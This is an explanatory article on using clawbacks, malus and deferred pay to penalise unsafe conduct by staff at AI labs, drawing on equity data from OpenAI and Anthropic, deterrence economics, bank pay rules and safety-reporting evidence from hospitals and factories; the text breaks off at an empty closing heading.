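# Compensation clawbacks and penalties tied to safety conduct at AI labs

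## How AI lab staff are paid, and how pay can be taken back

A clawback is a contract term that lets an employer take back pay it has already handed over. A malus term lets the employer cancel pay it has promised but not yet delivered. Banks adopted both after the 2008 financial crisis, and American stock exchanges now require listed companies to have a clawback for pay that was based on misstated accounts. A newer proposal would apply both to safety conduct at AI labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety conduct is what a person does, or fails to do, about a lab's safety duties, such as running the tests the lab's own rules require or reporting an incident.

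People at AI labs hold much of their wealth in their employer's stock, and falling behind rivals is bad for that stock. A penalty on pay might change how they behave, or it might just lead good researchers to move to a lab without one. Some people would apply penalties to all staff, some only to executives, and some to nobody. Much of the disagreement comes down to the unusual way labs pay their staff.

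### One grant, from the first payday to the clawback

In a hypothetical example, a lab hires a researcher on a good salary and grants her equity worth $4 million over four years. Each share is worth $100 on her first day, so the grant comes to 40,000 shares.

An employee's monthly salary is the hardest pay for a lab to take back. A bonus is easier because the lab can reduce it before paying it. If an employee breaks a rule in November, for example, the lab can cut the bonus it planned to pay in January, and the employee doesn't have to return any money.

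The equity can be stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which is normally the share's value on the day of the grant. If the stock rises from $100 to $150, each option is worth $50. If the stock falls to $80, an option that had to be used that day would be worth nothing. An RSU is a promise to hand over a share later if the employee meets certain conditions. When the share is worth $80, so is the RSU. In this example, her equity is in RSUs.

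The main condition is that she stays long enough for the units to vest, or become hers. Many vesting schedules start with a cliff, a first period in which nothing vests. With a one-year cliff and quarterly vesting after it, she gets 10,000 shares on her first anniversary and 2,500 every quarter after that. If she leaves in month eleven, she gets no shares.

Suppose the lab finds, thirty months in, that she skipped a safety test but signed it off. The stock is still at $100, so her 25,000 vested shares are worth $2.5 million and her 15,000 unvested units are worth $1.5 million.

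The lab can fire her. Vesting stops when her employment ends, so she would lose the whole $1.5 million, just as she would if she resigned. The lab needs no special clause for this. But it can't use dismissal to take only part of the money, and it loses a researcher.

Malus gives the lab a middle option. The lab could cancel 5,000 of her units, in effect fining her $500,000, and keep her on the team. The award agreement must allow this and name a trigger, which is the event or finding that lets the lab act.

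Deferral gives a lab more time to apply malus. Suppose the lab delivers each batch of shares three years after she has earned it. Her first 10,000 shares would then arrive at the end of year four. In month thirty the lab would still hold all 40,000 shares and could cancel the entire $4 million.

Without deferral, the lab can recover the $2.5 million that has already vested only through a clawback. By then she may have sold the shares, paid tax on them and bought a house. The lab has to ask for the money and sue her if she refuses. Under malus, the lab doesn't deliver the shares, and she has to go to court if she wants them.

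Some private companies also keep a right to repurchase an employee's shares, usually when the employee leaves. If the clause sets the price at market value, she receives $2.5 million in cash and misses only the later growth. A repurchase at a token price is effectively a clawback, because she loses nearly all the value of her shares.

The example so far assumed a flat share price, which is its least realistic part. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Had the researcher's shares risen in step, her 15,000 unvested units would be worth about $9 million, though a real share would have risen somewhat less because new share issues dilute existing ones. The same skipped test would then cost her six times as much. A penalty counted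 in shares depends on the share price and the date of hire, so a lab that wants the penalty to fit the offence would have to set it in dollars or as a fraction of a year's pay.

### What is at stake at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units, which gave them a claim on future profits up to a limit. National Law Review dates the end of that arrangement to 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a stated mission as well as to its shareholders. The restructuring gave current and former employees about 26% of the equity and removed the limit on payouts. In January 2026, OpenAI moved to ordinary RSUs. The old limit also capped how much staff could lose, so they can now gain more from the company's growth, and a penalty can take more from them.

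OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That is about six times what Google paid, adjusted for inflation, when it went public, and the total equals about 46% of OpenAI's revenue. *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS that draws on the Guardian, cites the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary, which show £168 million in share-based pay for 110 people in 2025, or a little over £1.5 million each, on top of cash pay of about £791,000. The stock figures are accounting costs, not cash that employees received, but by that measure the invented researcher's grant of $1 million a year is below OpenAI's average.

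According to Fore, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held no equity in the company as of February 2026 and drew a salary of $76,001 in 2024. A penalty could therefore take almost nothing from him, which is a problem for any scheme that would discipline a lab through its top executive's stock.

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company filed a confidential draft for a listing in June 2026. Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, priced its shares at $83, and began trading on 19 November.

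Anthropic's prospectus gives the best public view yet of what an AI lab's staff own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that, as of 30 September, they held options on 1.77 billion shares and RSUs for another 1.03 billion, together worth $232.5 billion at $83 a share. That averages nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The average leaves out the cost of exercising the options (small, at $2.91 a share) and hides enormous differences between employees. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites an estimate from Hill, a marketplace for private shares, that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, says 400 or more early hires hold that much. Both numbers are best treated as guesses, because IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential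 $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* notes that the filing does not break down individual holdings.

For penalties, the split between vested and unvested matters more than the total. At the end of September the paper gains on Anthropic's options stood at $119 billion, and about $73 billion of that had vested. The remaining $46 billion had not. The RSUs, worth about $85 billion at the listing price, still had a service condition to meet on the day of the listing. So something like $130 billion sat where a malus term could in principle have reached it, and at least $73 billion sat where only a clawback could. (The sum mixes a September valuation with a November price, so it is rough.)

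At the end of June, $50.1 billion of the $98.2 billion in option gains had vested, according to IBTimes UK. That was 51%, and three months later the vested share was 61%. Every quarter that a lab has no malus term, more of its staff's existing wealth vests and can no longer be cancelled under one, although new grants keep adding to the unvested amount.

Executive pay follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million in 2025, according to Financial Express's report on the prospectus. Only $654,167 of that was salary. RSUs made up $9.26 million and options $4.03 million, and most of the rest went on personal security and a share buyback. In *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, Gerut (2026) values the 2026 grants to Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, at about $505 million each if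 Anthropic is worth $2 trillion. The RSUs in these grants pay out quarterly over several years, as long as the two stay at the company.

The grant held by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, has nearly the same structure as the invented one. In 2024 he received 14 million options at $1.30. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. At the end of 2025, about 8.2 million had not yet vested, and at the share value of $17.66 the gain on those was about $134 million. A malus term could have made that entire gain subject to forfeiture.

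If Anthropic dismisses Rao without cause, his contract gives him twelve months' salary and twelve further months of vesting. The Amodeis get two years' salary and the same extra vesting. An executive fired for cause can therefore receive many millions of dollars less than one fired without cause, so it matters greatly whether the agreement's definition of cause would cover a safety failure.

### What a penalty could punish

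"Unsafe conduct" covers very different things. Five of them come up most naturally, and they don't suit a penalty on pay equally well.

Security breaches are the easiest violations to trace to one person. If someone copies model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an unauthorized machine, the system log records who did it and when. A skipped test can usually be traced to one person too, because someone was assigned to run it, but a manager who set an impossible deadline may deserve more of the blame than the engineer who skipped the required test.

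Concealing an incident is also the act of individuals, sometimes several together. It differs in timing, because successful concealment may not come out for years, and by then the shares have vested. Ordinary malus would be too late, and only long deferral or a clawback would still let the lab withhold or recover the money.

Retaliation, such as demoting a colleague who raised a safety concern, can also be traced to a specific person, but it is harder to prove. The demotion is on record without its motive, and the manager will have another explanation ready.

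Approving an unsafe release involves several people. Researchers supply the test results, a safety team gives its view, and executives or a board decide. Each of them may have acted reasonably on what they knew, and whether the release was unsafe may become clear only months later. A lab could fine everyone who signed, only the most senior person, or anyone who withheld information from the others, but only the last option punishes an individual act.

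OpenAI's documents make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) has separate entries for security misuse, for violations of rules on the safe development, testing or use of AI, and for retaliation. In an undated version of the policy, the definition of misconduct covers breaches of law or company policy, including "intentional violations of AI policies". That version defines "AI safety concerns" separately, to include unsafe model behaviour and inadequate mitigations, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. A bad release that went through all the proper steps would fit the second definition but possibly not the first. The word "intentional" also leaves unclear how OpenAI would treat an engineer who carelessly skipped a test.

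### What the labs' published rules provide

No AI lab is publicly known to tie clawbacks to safety conduct. Award agreements are mostly private, so a lab could have such a term without outsiders knowing. Still, a lab that wanted the term to deter staff would have a strong reason to tell them about it.

Anthropic comes closest to a published safety penalty. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for testing and securing its most capable models, and a separate policy of February 2026 covers reporting breaches of those rules. The reporting policy provides for discipline up to dismissal but does not mention recovering pay. Anthropic also has a clawback policy, but the trigger that Financial Express reports from the prospectus is a financial restatement, meaning a correction of published accounts. An executive who hid a failed safety test would not trigger it unless the accounts also had to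 be corrected. The company also bars executives from hedging their shares, meaning they cannot buy protection against a fall in the shares' value. A safety penalty would need a similar ban, since an executive who could insure against losing stock would have less to fear from the penalty. Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

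OpenAI's published rules mainly protect employees who speak up. The company says its policy guarantees employees' right to raise issues, including AI safety, and the policy forbids retaliation. Staff may have limited ability to rely on it in court, however. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights and that the usual American "at-will" contract lets management dismiss people as it sees fit. The equity of departing staff has already caused controversy at OpenAI, which dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its exit agreements after a public outcry in May 2024.

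The only evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is that no safety clawback is publicly known, which is weaker evidence than a published policy would be.

Lawyers could draft a vesting condition tied to a safety test, since they already draft them for more unusual goals, so difficulty of drafting does not explain these pay terms. Before its listing in June 2026, SpaceX gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, Gerut reports. Both awards depend on the company's market value. One also depends on a human colony on Mars, and the other on data centres in space.

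Under their published rules, labs have no financial penalty for unsafe conduct short of dismissal. At current share prices, dismissal is a severe penalty for someone with a lot of unvested stock but a mild one for an early employee whose options vested years ago, even though the early employee may well be more senior.

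## The case for putting pay at risk

Staff at AI labs hold a great deal of unvested stock, which they lose if they leave. Supporters of pay penalties want poor safety conduct to put that stock at risk too. Their reasoning comes from the economics of crime, and bank regulators adopted it after the 2008 crisis.

In a 1968 essay, the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time some other way (reprinted in *Crime and Punishment*, Becker 1974). He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. An employer that accepts this doesn't have to guess which recruits are honest, because it can change what a violation costs them.

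### Unvested pay as a bond

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied the idea to police and other officials who can take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model with four quantities: the official's wage, the wage he could earn elsewhere, the bribe and the chance of detection. If his employer catches him, he loses his job and has to work for the wage he could earn elsewhere. The more his job pays above that wage, the more he risks by taking a bribe.

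The employer can hold the extra pay back until later in an official's career. This is expensive, but *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a set of study notes, describes a two-period version in which the employer recovers the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee. In effect, the official joins by paying a deposit, which economists call a bond, and gets it back if he stays honest.

Hardly any employers charge people for a job. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) doubted that a shortage of cash could fully explain this, since most workers have at least some savings. At an AI lab, unvested stock can take the place of cash. A researcher with $3 million of unvested stock has in effect posted a $3 million bond, as long as the lab has the right to cancel the stock for misconduct.

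The bond deters her when

p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

Here p is the chance that the lab detects the misconduct, L is the pay she would lose, and G is her gain from the misconduct. The remaining term discounts the loss for delay, where r is her yearly discount rate and t is the number of years before she loses the pay.

Suppose an employee could meet a deadline and collect a $400,000 bonus by skipping a safety test, and that the lab would find out either immediately or never. If she would lose $3 million when caught, a 10% chance of detection makes her expected loss $300,000, so on these numbers she skips the test. At 20%, her expected loss is $600,000, and she runs it. The break-even point is a little over 13%, or about 12% if the lab also takes back the bonus when it catches her.

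A lab could also leave detection at 10% and raise the bond above $4 million. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine deters them just as well. It also costs less, because better detection takes police, courts and equipment, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. In the simplest model by Dickens and colleagues, a profit-maximising firm spends nothing on monitoring and relies on a very large bond.

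Real firms monitor workers heavily instead of checking rarely and punishing severely. Dickens and colleagues found that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and that firms looked at every expense claim. The explanations they found most plausible were that the law restricts penalty clauses and that harsh punishment damages morale. A firm holding an employee's large bond may also be tempted to find her guilty so it can keep the money. Sending the money to charity doesn't fully solve this, because a manager can still threaten her with the loss to get more work out of her.

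An enormous penalty can't make up for a lab's inability to detect safety violations. The lab needs a decent chance of catching people, and putting their unvested stock at risk then makes that chance a stronger deterrent.

### Waiting for the evidence

The example assumed that the lab finds out immediately. Suppose instead that the $3 million vests in full at the end of year two, and the lab discovers the skipped test at the end of year three. Without a clawback or a longer deferral, the expected penalty on that stock is zero, even if detection is certain.

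Suppose the lab chooses deferral and holds the stock until the end of year three. If her discount rate is 15% a year, $3 million three years away is worth $1.97 million to her today. A 20% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $395,000, slightly less than the $400,000 gain, so the detection rate that deterred her before no longer does.

Deferral also makes the job less attractive, because she waits an extra year for her money whether or not she breaks a rule. To make up for that, the lab would have to raise the grant by 15%, to $3.45 million. Her expected loss would then be about $454,000, which is enough to deter her again. The raise costs the lab $450,000, and it would have to offer the same terms to colleagues who would never have skipped a test.

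Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) give a general model of this trade-off in *Only Time Will Tell*. An employee makes one choice that the employer can't see, such as whether to work carefully, and evidence about it arrives over time. The record never becomes less informative, because the employer can ignore later signals that turn out to be noise. But the employee is more impatient than the employer, so each extra year of deferral has a cost.

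The 2019 working-paper version gives a rule for an employee who is indifferent to risk and would take the job anyway. The employer should delay pay while the value of the evidence grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of the employee's impatience, and pay when the two rates are equal.

To illustrate the length of the wait with invented numbers, suppose serious flaws surface in careful work at a rate of 10% a year and in careless work at 30%. A clean record is then the best evidence of care, and in the model its value as evidence after t years is 1 − e^(−0.2t), which is zero on the first day, 0.33 after two years and 0.63 after five. If the employee's discount rate is ten percentage points above the employer's, the best payout date is about five and a half years after the work. An ordinary four-year grant would have fully vested by then, even if the employee did the work in her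 first week.

If careless work failed at 60% a year instead, the best date would come forward to about three and a half years, because the lab would learn sooner. Doubling the gap in discount rates would have almost the same effect. (A better outside option also shortens the best deferral in the working paper, which matters for researchers with rival offers.)

Deferring pay is therefore useful for harms that come to light eventually but slowly, such as a stolen copy of a model that turns up years later. It is much less useful for a skipped test that an auditor could find the next month.

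### How bank regulators used the argument

The central problem in banking was harm that emerged slowly. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) blamed part of the financial crisis on bonuses that rewarded short-term profit while the risks stayed with the bank. The Forum, an international body of financial authorities that soon became the Financial Stability Board, compared two employees who earn their bank the same profit in a year. Many banks would have paid them about the same, even though one is a trader who closes every position by evening and the other makes long-term loans, which bring in large fees at once but can go bad for years afterwards.

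The Forum wanted banks to adjust pay for the risks each employee took, and to spread the payout over the period in which those risks could cause losses. One suggestion was to put some or all of a year's bonus into something like an escrow account. The bank would reverse the award if the firm or the positions the employee had taken on did badly. Leaving the bank would not release the money early. The Forum noted that ordinary vesting doesn't work this way, because an employee forfeits unvested stock only by leaving.

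The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (September 2009) gave specific figures for putting pay at risk. For senior executives and others whose actions materially affect a bank's risk, the Board suggested deferring 40 to 60% of variable pay, and more than 60% for the most senior. Deferral should last at least three years. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments, and staff should promise not to hedge.

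An AI lab that pays mainly in four-year equity only partly meets these standards. A bank that defers a bonus holds back pay for work the employee has finished, while a lab's unvested stock mostly pays for work still to come. A researcher's first-year shares usually vest by the end of that year or soon after, long before anyone can judge how well she tested a model.

The 2009 rules mostly concerned financial losses. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board proposed guidance that applied the same reasoning to misconduct, which can take longer to surface. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, the final guidance defines misconduct as falling short of expected standards, including a firm's internal ones. Breaking a lab's testing rules would fit that definition.

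The Forum based its case partly on opinion surveys, in which more than 80% of market participants thought pay had contributed to the build-up of risk, though few thought it was the only cause. Studies of whether deferral changed bankers' conduct came later.

### Why owning shares is not enough

An extra penalty may still be useful for staff who own a large stake in a lab, even though they already lose money if it causes a scandal. Before the crisis, many banks relied on similar incentives, paying senior staff heavily in stock with vesting restrictions. The Forum reported a common view that this had not been enough to offset the incentive to take risks. Employees concentrated on getting the stock and worried less about what might happen to it afterwards. Below the top level, most thought their own actions had almost no effect on the share price. Many also believed investors cared mainly about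 short-term results.

An AI researcher has similar reasons to discount her effect on the share price, and timing adds to the problem. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) models an employee with two tasks: winning business, which the employer sees immediately, and diligence, whose results emerge only gradually. Releasing a model resembles the first task, and testing it resembles the second. Investors can reward a launch the same day but may need years to learn that the testing was poor.

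Even investors with perfect foresight would count only part of the harm. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a firm's liability stops at what it can pay, and its victims bear the rest. The rewards for reaching the market first also push labs to underinvest in safety, according to the same analysis.

Suppose a lab worth $400 billion is considering an early release. There is a 99% chance that the release raises the lab's value by 2%, and a 1% chance that it causes $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the lab. Shareholders have an expected gain of about $7.9 billion and an expected loss of $4 billion, so they favour the release. But the expected damage is $10 billion, which exceeds the expected gain (leaving aside any benefit to the model's users). An employee with $3 million of stock likewise has an expected gain of about $59,000 and an expected loss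 of $30,000, and owning more stock would give her more reason to favour the release.

*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong with comments from September 2024, applies this worry to the people who decide whether a model is safe. Their equity would probably fall in value if the lab stopped releasing models, so anyone who warns that a model is unsafe may lose a lot of money. The post proposes paying them in cash.

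One commenter said the best objection he knew of, which he did not fully endorse, was that colleagues may take a warning more seriously when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Another replied that a lab should act on the estimated risk regardless of what the evaluator stands to lose. A commenter estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 mid-level engineers and researchers would cost $600 million a year, but others replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations.

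Plain cash would remove the conflict of interest, but an evaluator who has already received all her pay has nothing to forfeit. Deferred cash avoids this problem and seems a better design for safety evaluators than either ordinary equity or ordinary cash. A lab could set aside a fixed sum for each evaluator and cancel it if she signed off on a test she had not run, but not because she delayed a release. The 2009 bank standards allowed deferred cash, and the Forum had also asked banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee.

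### The small breach before the disaster

The argument is weakest for major releases, where a lab would most like it to work, because many people contribute to each one. Suppose a lab could cancel $3 million of stock for each of twenty employees if a model caused serious harm. If one engineer's extra care lowered the chance of that harm by one percentage point, it would save her $30,000 in expected penalties, which is far too little to offset a $400,000 bonus for finishing on time.

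Some harms will never be traced to anyone at a lab. A criminal may use a chatbot to plan a fraud, and investigators may be unable to tell whether more careful testing would have prevented it. In the terms of *Only Time Will Tell*, the evidence doesn't improve with time, so the lab would impose the cost of deferring pay without learning anything from the delay.

The penalty also loses its force in a true catastrophe. If the catastrophe bankrupts the lab, the unvested stock is worthless whether or not anyone cancels it. If it kills huge numbers of people, the employee will have much worse things to worry about than a lost grant. The Forum also warned that pay tied purely to outcomes encourages people, especially those who expect to leave soon, to take gambles that earn them money in most years but occasionally fail terribly.

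Whether a $3 million penalty would deter the Anthropic employees with an estimated $100 million or more depends on why they would break the rule. If they would do it for money, the penalty can deter them almost as well as it deters less wealthy colleagues. The deterrence condition above is in dollars, whereas Becker's own version uses utility, meaning how much the money matters to the person. A common assumption is that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally at every level. On that assumption, a researcher with $4 million in total, including the $3 million at risk, would forgo the $400,000 gain once the chance of detection passed about 8%. For someone with $100 million, the threshold would be about 13%. The gap is small because the $400,000 also matters less to the richer employee.

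But she may have a motive other than money, such as beating a rival lab, protecting a friend or seeing her own model released, and wealth doesn't weaken those motives. Under the same assumption, losing $3 million hurts the researcher with $4 million about 45 times as much as it hurts the one with $100 million. The objection is right in this case, and it applies to many of the senior people whose decisions matter most.

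Defenders of penalties can concede much of this, because penalties can deter disasters indirectly by targeting the small breaches that come before them, such as a skipped test, model weights on an unauthorised machine or an unfiled incident report. The Forum thought that clawbacks for bad outcomes might need observable and verifiable measures to stand up legally, but that fraud and breaches of risk policy were already grounds for dismissal in most countries and should therefore be a basis for clawbacks.

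A small breach fits the deterrence condition much better. Suppose a lab audits a quarter of all signed-off tests within a month and cancels $200,000 of unvested stock when it finds a false signature. An engineer who signs off a test she skipped faces an expected loss of $50,000, which is probably plenty to deter her if skipping it would only save a weekend of work. The lab doesn't have to trace any harm to her, divide the blame among twenty people, or defer pay for five years, and her stock still has its value when the audit takes place. A moderate penalty should also damage morale less than the loss of a whole grant would. Dickens and colleagues identified damage to morale as one of the limits on large bonds.

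Targeting penalties at small breaches doesn't solve the problem of wealthy employees, since losing $200,000 matters even less to someone with $100 million. Setting the penalty as a share of unvested stock would help only with rich employees who still have a lot of it.

The approach also assumes that disasters usually begin with a broken rule. If they do, deterring breaches makes disasters less likely, provided that staff don't simply learn to hide breaches better. But a lab can follow all its rules and still release a dangerous model because the tests were inadequate or the executives accepted too much risk. A penalty for breaking rules would not apply to that decision. The lab must also be willing to enforce the penalty, which would sometimes mean fining an employee for skipping a test when doing so caused no visible harm and helped release a valuable model on time.

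## The case against penalties on pay

Opponents of pay penalties think safety depends on people reporting errors, including their own, and that financial penalties lead people to hide them. Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks, and the model does badly. A week later she notices something nobody else knows, that she gave the model the wrong tools and the result is far too reassuring. If she tells her manager, the lab can repeat the test in a day, but if she keeps quiet, it may release a dangerous model.

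Fining an employee for botched tests might make her more careful, but it also gives her a reason not to report the mistake. Opponents worry more about unreported mistakes, because a lab can't fix an error it doesn't know about.

### Just culture

Many safety specialists in aviation and health care favour a "just culture", which means excusing honest mistakes while punishing recklessness. Under this approach, the engineer who mixed up the tools would get help repeating the test, while an engineer who signed off a test she had never run would still face discipline. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, similarly want an environment for patient safety that balances the need for reports against the need for discipline.

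A supporter of just culture could therefore accept a fine for the forged signature, but not for every error or bad outcome. The hard cases fall in between, such as that of an engineer who skipped a checklist because her whole team skips it. Before she reports anything, she has to guess whether the lab will call that a mistake or recklessness.

American aviation has a well-known scheme of this kind, in which pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the violation some other way, it generally waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The penalties are much smaller than an AI researcher's stock grant, so the scheme is better evidence of how to design immunity than of how people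 behave with millions of dollars at risk.

### When an employee will own up

Whether the engineer reports her mistake depends partly on what silence would cost her. Let F be the penalty if the lab finds the error without her help, q the chance that it does, and S the penalty if she reports it herself. Silence costs her q × F on average, so she has a financial reason to report only if

S < q × F

If an employee faces a $200,000 fine for an error and the lab has a 10% chance of discovering it, staying silent costs her $20,000 on average. Reporting the error would be cheaper only if the lab cut her fine by more than 90%, to less than $20,000. Halving the fine for people who come forward would work only if the lab found more than half of all errors on its own.

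A bigger fine doesn't solve the problem if the discount stays the same, because both sides of the condition grow together. A bigger fine also gives the engineer more reason to hide what happened. If deleting a log cut the chance of discovery from 10% to 5%, it would save her $10,000 on average when the fine is $200,000, and $150,000 when it is $3 million. This is a serious problem for Becker's idea that an employer can make up for rare detection with a very large penalty.

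The engineer also has to trust the lab's judgment. Suppose the lab fines people who hide mistakes and excuses those who report honest ones, but sometimes judges a reported honest mistake to be reckless and imposes the full fine. If a hidden mistake has a 10% chance of being discovered, reporting lowers her expected fine only if she is more than 90% sure that the lab will believe her.

Owning up can also lead to embarrassment or a lost promotion. If avoiding these is worth $30,000 to her, even complete forgiveness won't persuade her to report when silence costs $20,000. But plenty of people would report anyway because they don't want their lab to release a dangerous model. The condition applies to people who need a financial reason to report, and a lab can't easily tell in advance who they are.

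### Errors on hospital wards

The best-known evidence that fear affects reporting comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. Detected error rates were higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors.

Her explanation was that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. The study was part of a larger project in which investigators visited the wards at least daily, asked staff about errors and read patients' records. Checking records could catch some errors that nurses didn't mention, but the count still depended partly on what nurses chose to say.

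Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes how the units differed. In the punitive ones, managers tended to wear business suits, and a nurse who had made an error said she was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open ones, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. These differences appeared between wards of the same hospital, and Edmondson attributed them to small work groups of about four to 20 people. If AI labs are similar, a company-wide promise not to punish honest mistakes may do little for an engineer whose team leader humiliates people.

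Edmondson studied only eight units. She had no independent count of undetected errors, so the better-liked units could in principle have made more errors. The study gives good reason to distrust low error counts, but none of the nurses stood to lose stock, so it can't show how much a $200,000 fine would reduce reporting.

### Bonuses for safe factories

Factories have tried using money to improve safety, usually as a reward. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes two types of scheme. Rate-based schemes reward workers when few injuries are reported, for example with a $100 bonus for an injury-free year. Behaviour-based schemes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard.

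When a bonus depends on injury rates, a worker can earn it by hiding an injury. BP tied bonuses at its Texas City refinery to low injury rates. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions, though this doesn't prove that the bonuses stopped anyone from reporting them.

GAO reviewed 26 American studies of workplace safety from 2001 to 2011. Only six evaluated incentive schemes, and only two of those measured the effect on injury reporting. Neither found an effect. One relied on nurses in two states to estimate how often people at their workplace reported injuries, and those estimates may be inaccurate. The other covered only behaviour-based schemes, which raise less concern about underreporting.

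Three of the six studies found that incentives reduced injury rates. Two of these combined behaviour-based and rate-based schemes, so they can't show which type worked. The third, by Hinze (2002), separated them and found that behaviour-based schemes reduced injury rates and rate-based ones had no effect. These studies are the best evidence in GAO's review for using money, but none measured how the schemes affected reporting, so the lower rates may reflect fewer injuries or fewer reports of them. Researchers also lacked access to workers' medical records, which might have revealed unreported injuries.

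GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials. Several thought rate-based schemes discourage reporting, especially when injuries are easy to hide, rewards are large, or a whole team loses its reward if one member gets hurt. AI labs have similar conditions. The engineer could easily hide her wrong test setup, her stock is worth far more than a factory bonus, and if her report delayed a release, her colleagues' stock could lose value too.

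There is even less evidence about punishment. A study of a large retail chain found signs that drug tests after accidents discouraged staff from reporting minor injuries. GAO found no studies of demerit systems, which discipline workers for unsafe behaviour, although it estimated that 69% of American manufacturers had one. A lab that cancelled an employee's stock over a skipped safety test would be running a demerit system, so studies of those systems would be the most relevant evidence on pay penalties.

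GAO suggested that giving workers demerits after they report an injury may make them hide the next one, while demerits for not wearing protective gear may have no effect on reporting. At an AI lab, fines for skipped tests found in random audits should therefore do less harm than fines based on employees' own incident reports.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, prefers rewards for taking part in safety work. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's examples: T-shirts for members of safety committees, modest rewards for suggestions, and a party when the whole company finishes its safety training. Rewards this small won't outweigh the risk of losing $200,000, but a lab could pay a much larger bonus to anyone who finds a flaw in a safety test, including their own. It would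 have to limit the bonus to serious flaws, or people would have a reason to report trivial ones and perhaps even to plant some.

### Transocean's best year

Transocean's bonuses for 2010 show how badly an injury count can measure safety. On 20 April that year, its Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still called 2010 the "best year in safety performance" in its history, by its own statistical measures. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called this the corporate public relations blunder of the year.

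Transocean (2011) told the Securities and Exchange Commission in a letter that safety had determined a quarter of each executive's cash bonus. Half of that quarter depended on the rate of recordable injuries, which counts a death the same as any injury that needs more than minor first aid. The other half depended on a severity score that gave 30 points for a death and 15 for an injury that kept someone off work for more than six months.

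Transocean averaged these incidents over all the hours its staff worked worldwide. The injury rate was 0.74, just above its target of 0.73, and the severity score was 35.4, better than its target of 38. The formula would have paid executives 115% of their target safety bonus in the year of the disaster.

The pay committee then cut the injury-rate half to zero because of the deaths, as the chief executive, Steven Newman, had recommended. That left 67.4% of the target safety bonus. Newman's total bonus was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). By Transocean's percentages, about $140,000 of that was for safety, and the committee's decision cost him about $100,000. His whole pay package was worth $5.8 million. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reported that, after the bad press, executives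 said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

The injury count was a poor measure of the danger of a blowout, though nothing in the letter suggests that anyone hid an injury. A lab that paid bonuses for a low number of incidents could make the same mistake by counting a stolen model and a minor error in a log as one incident each.

The case doesn't help supporters of penalties much either. After deaths in four operating regions in 2009, the committee cancelled the executives' entire bonuses for that year, and the rig exploded the following April. A single accident can't show whether the penalty had any effect. But after that much worse accident, the committee cancelled only part of the safety bonus, which gave executives little idea of how much pay they would lose after a death.

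### Cash for the people who judge the risk

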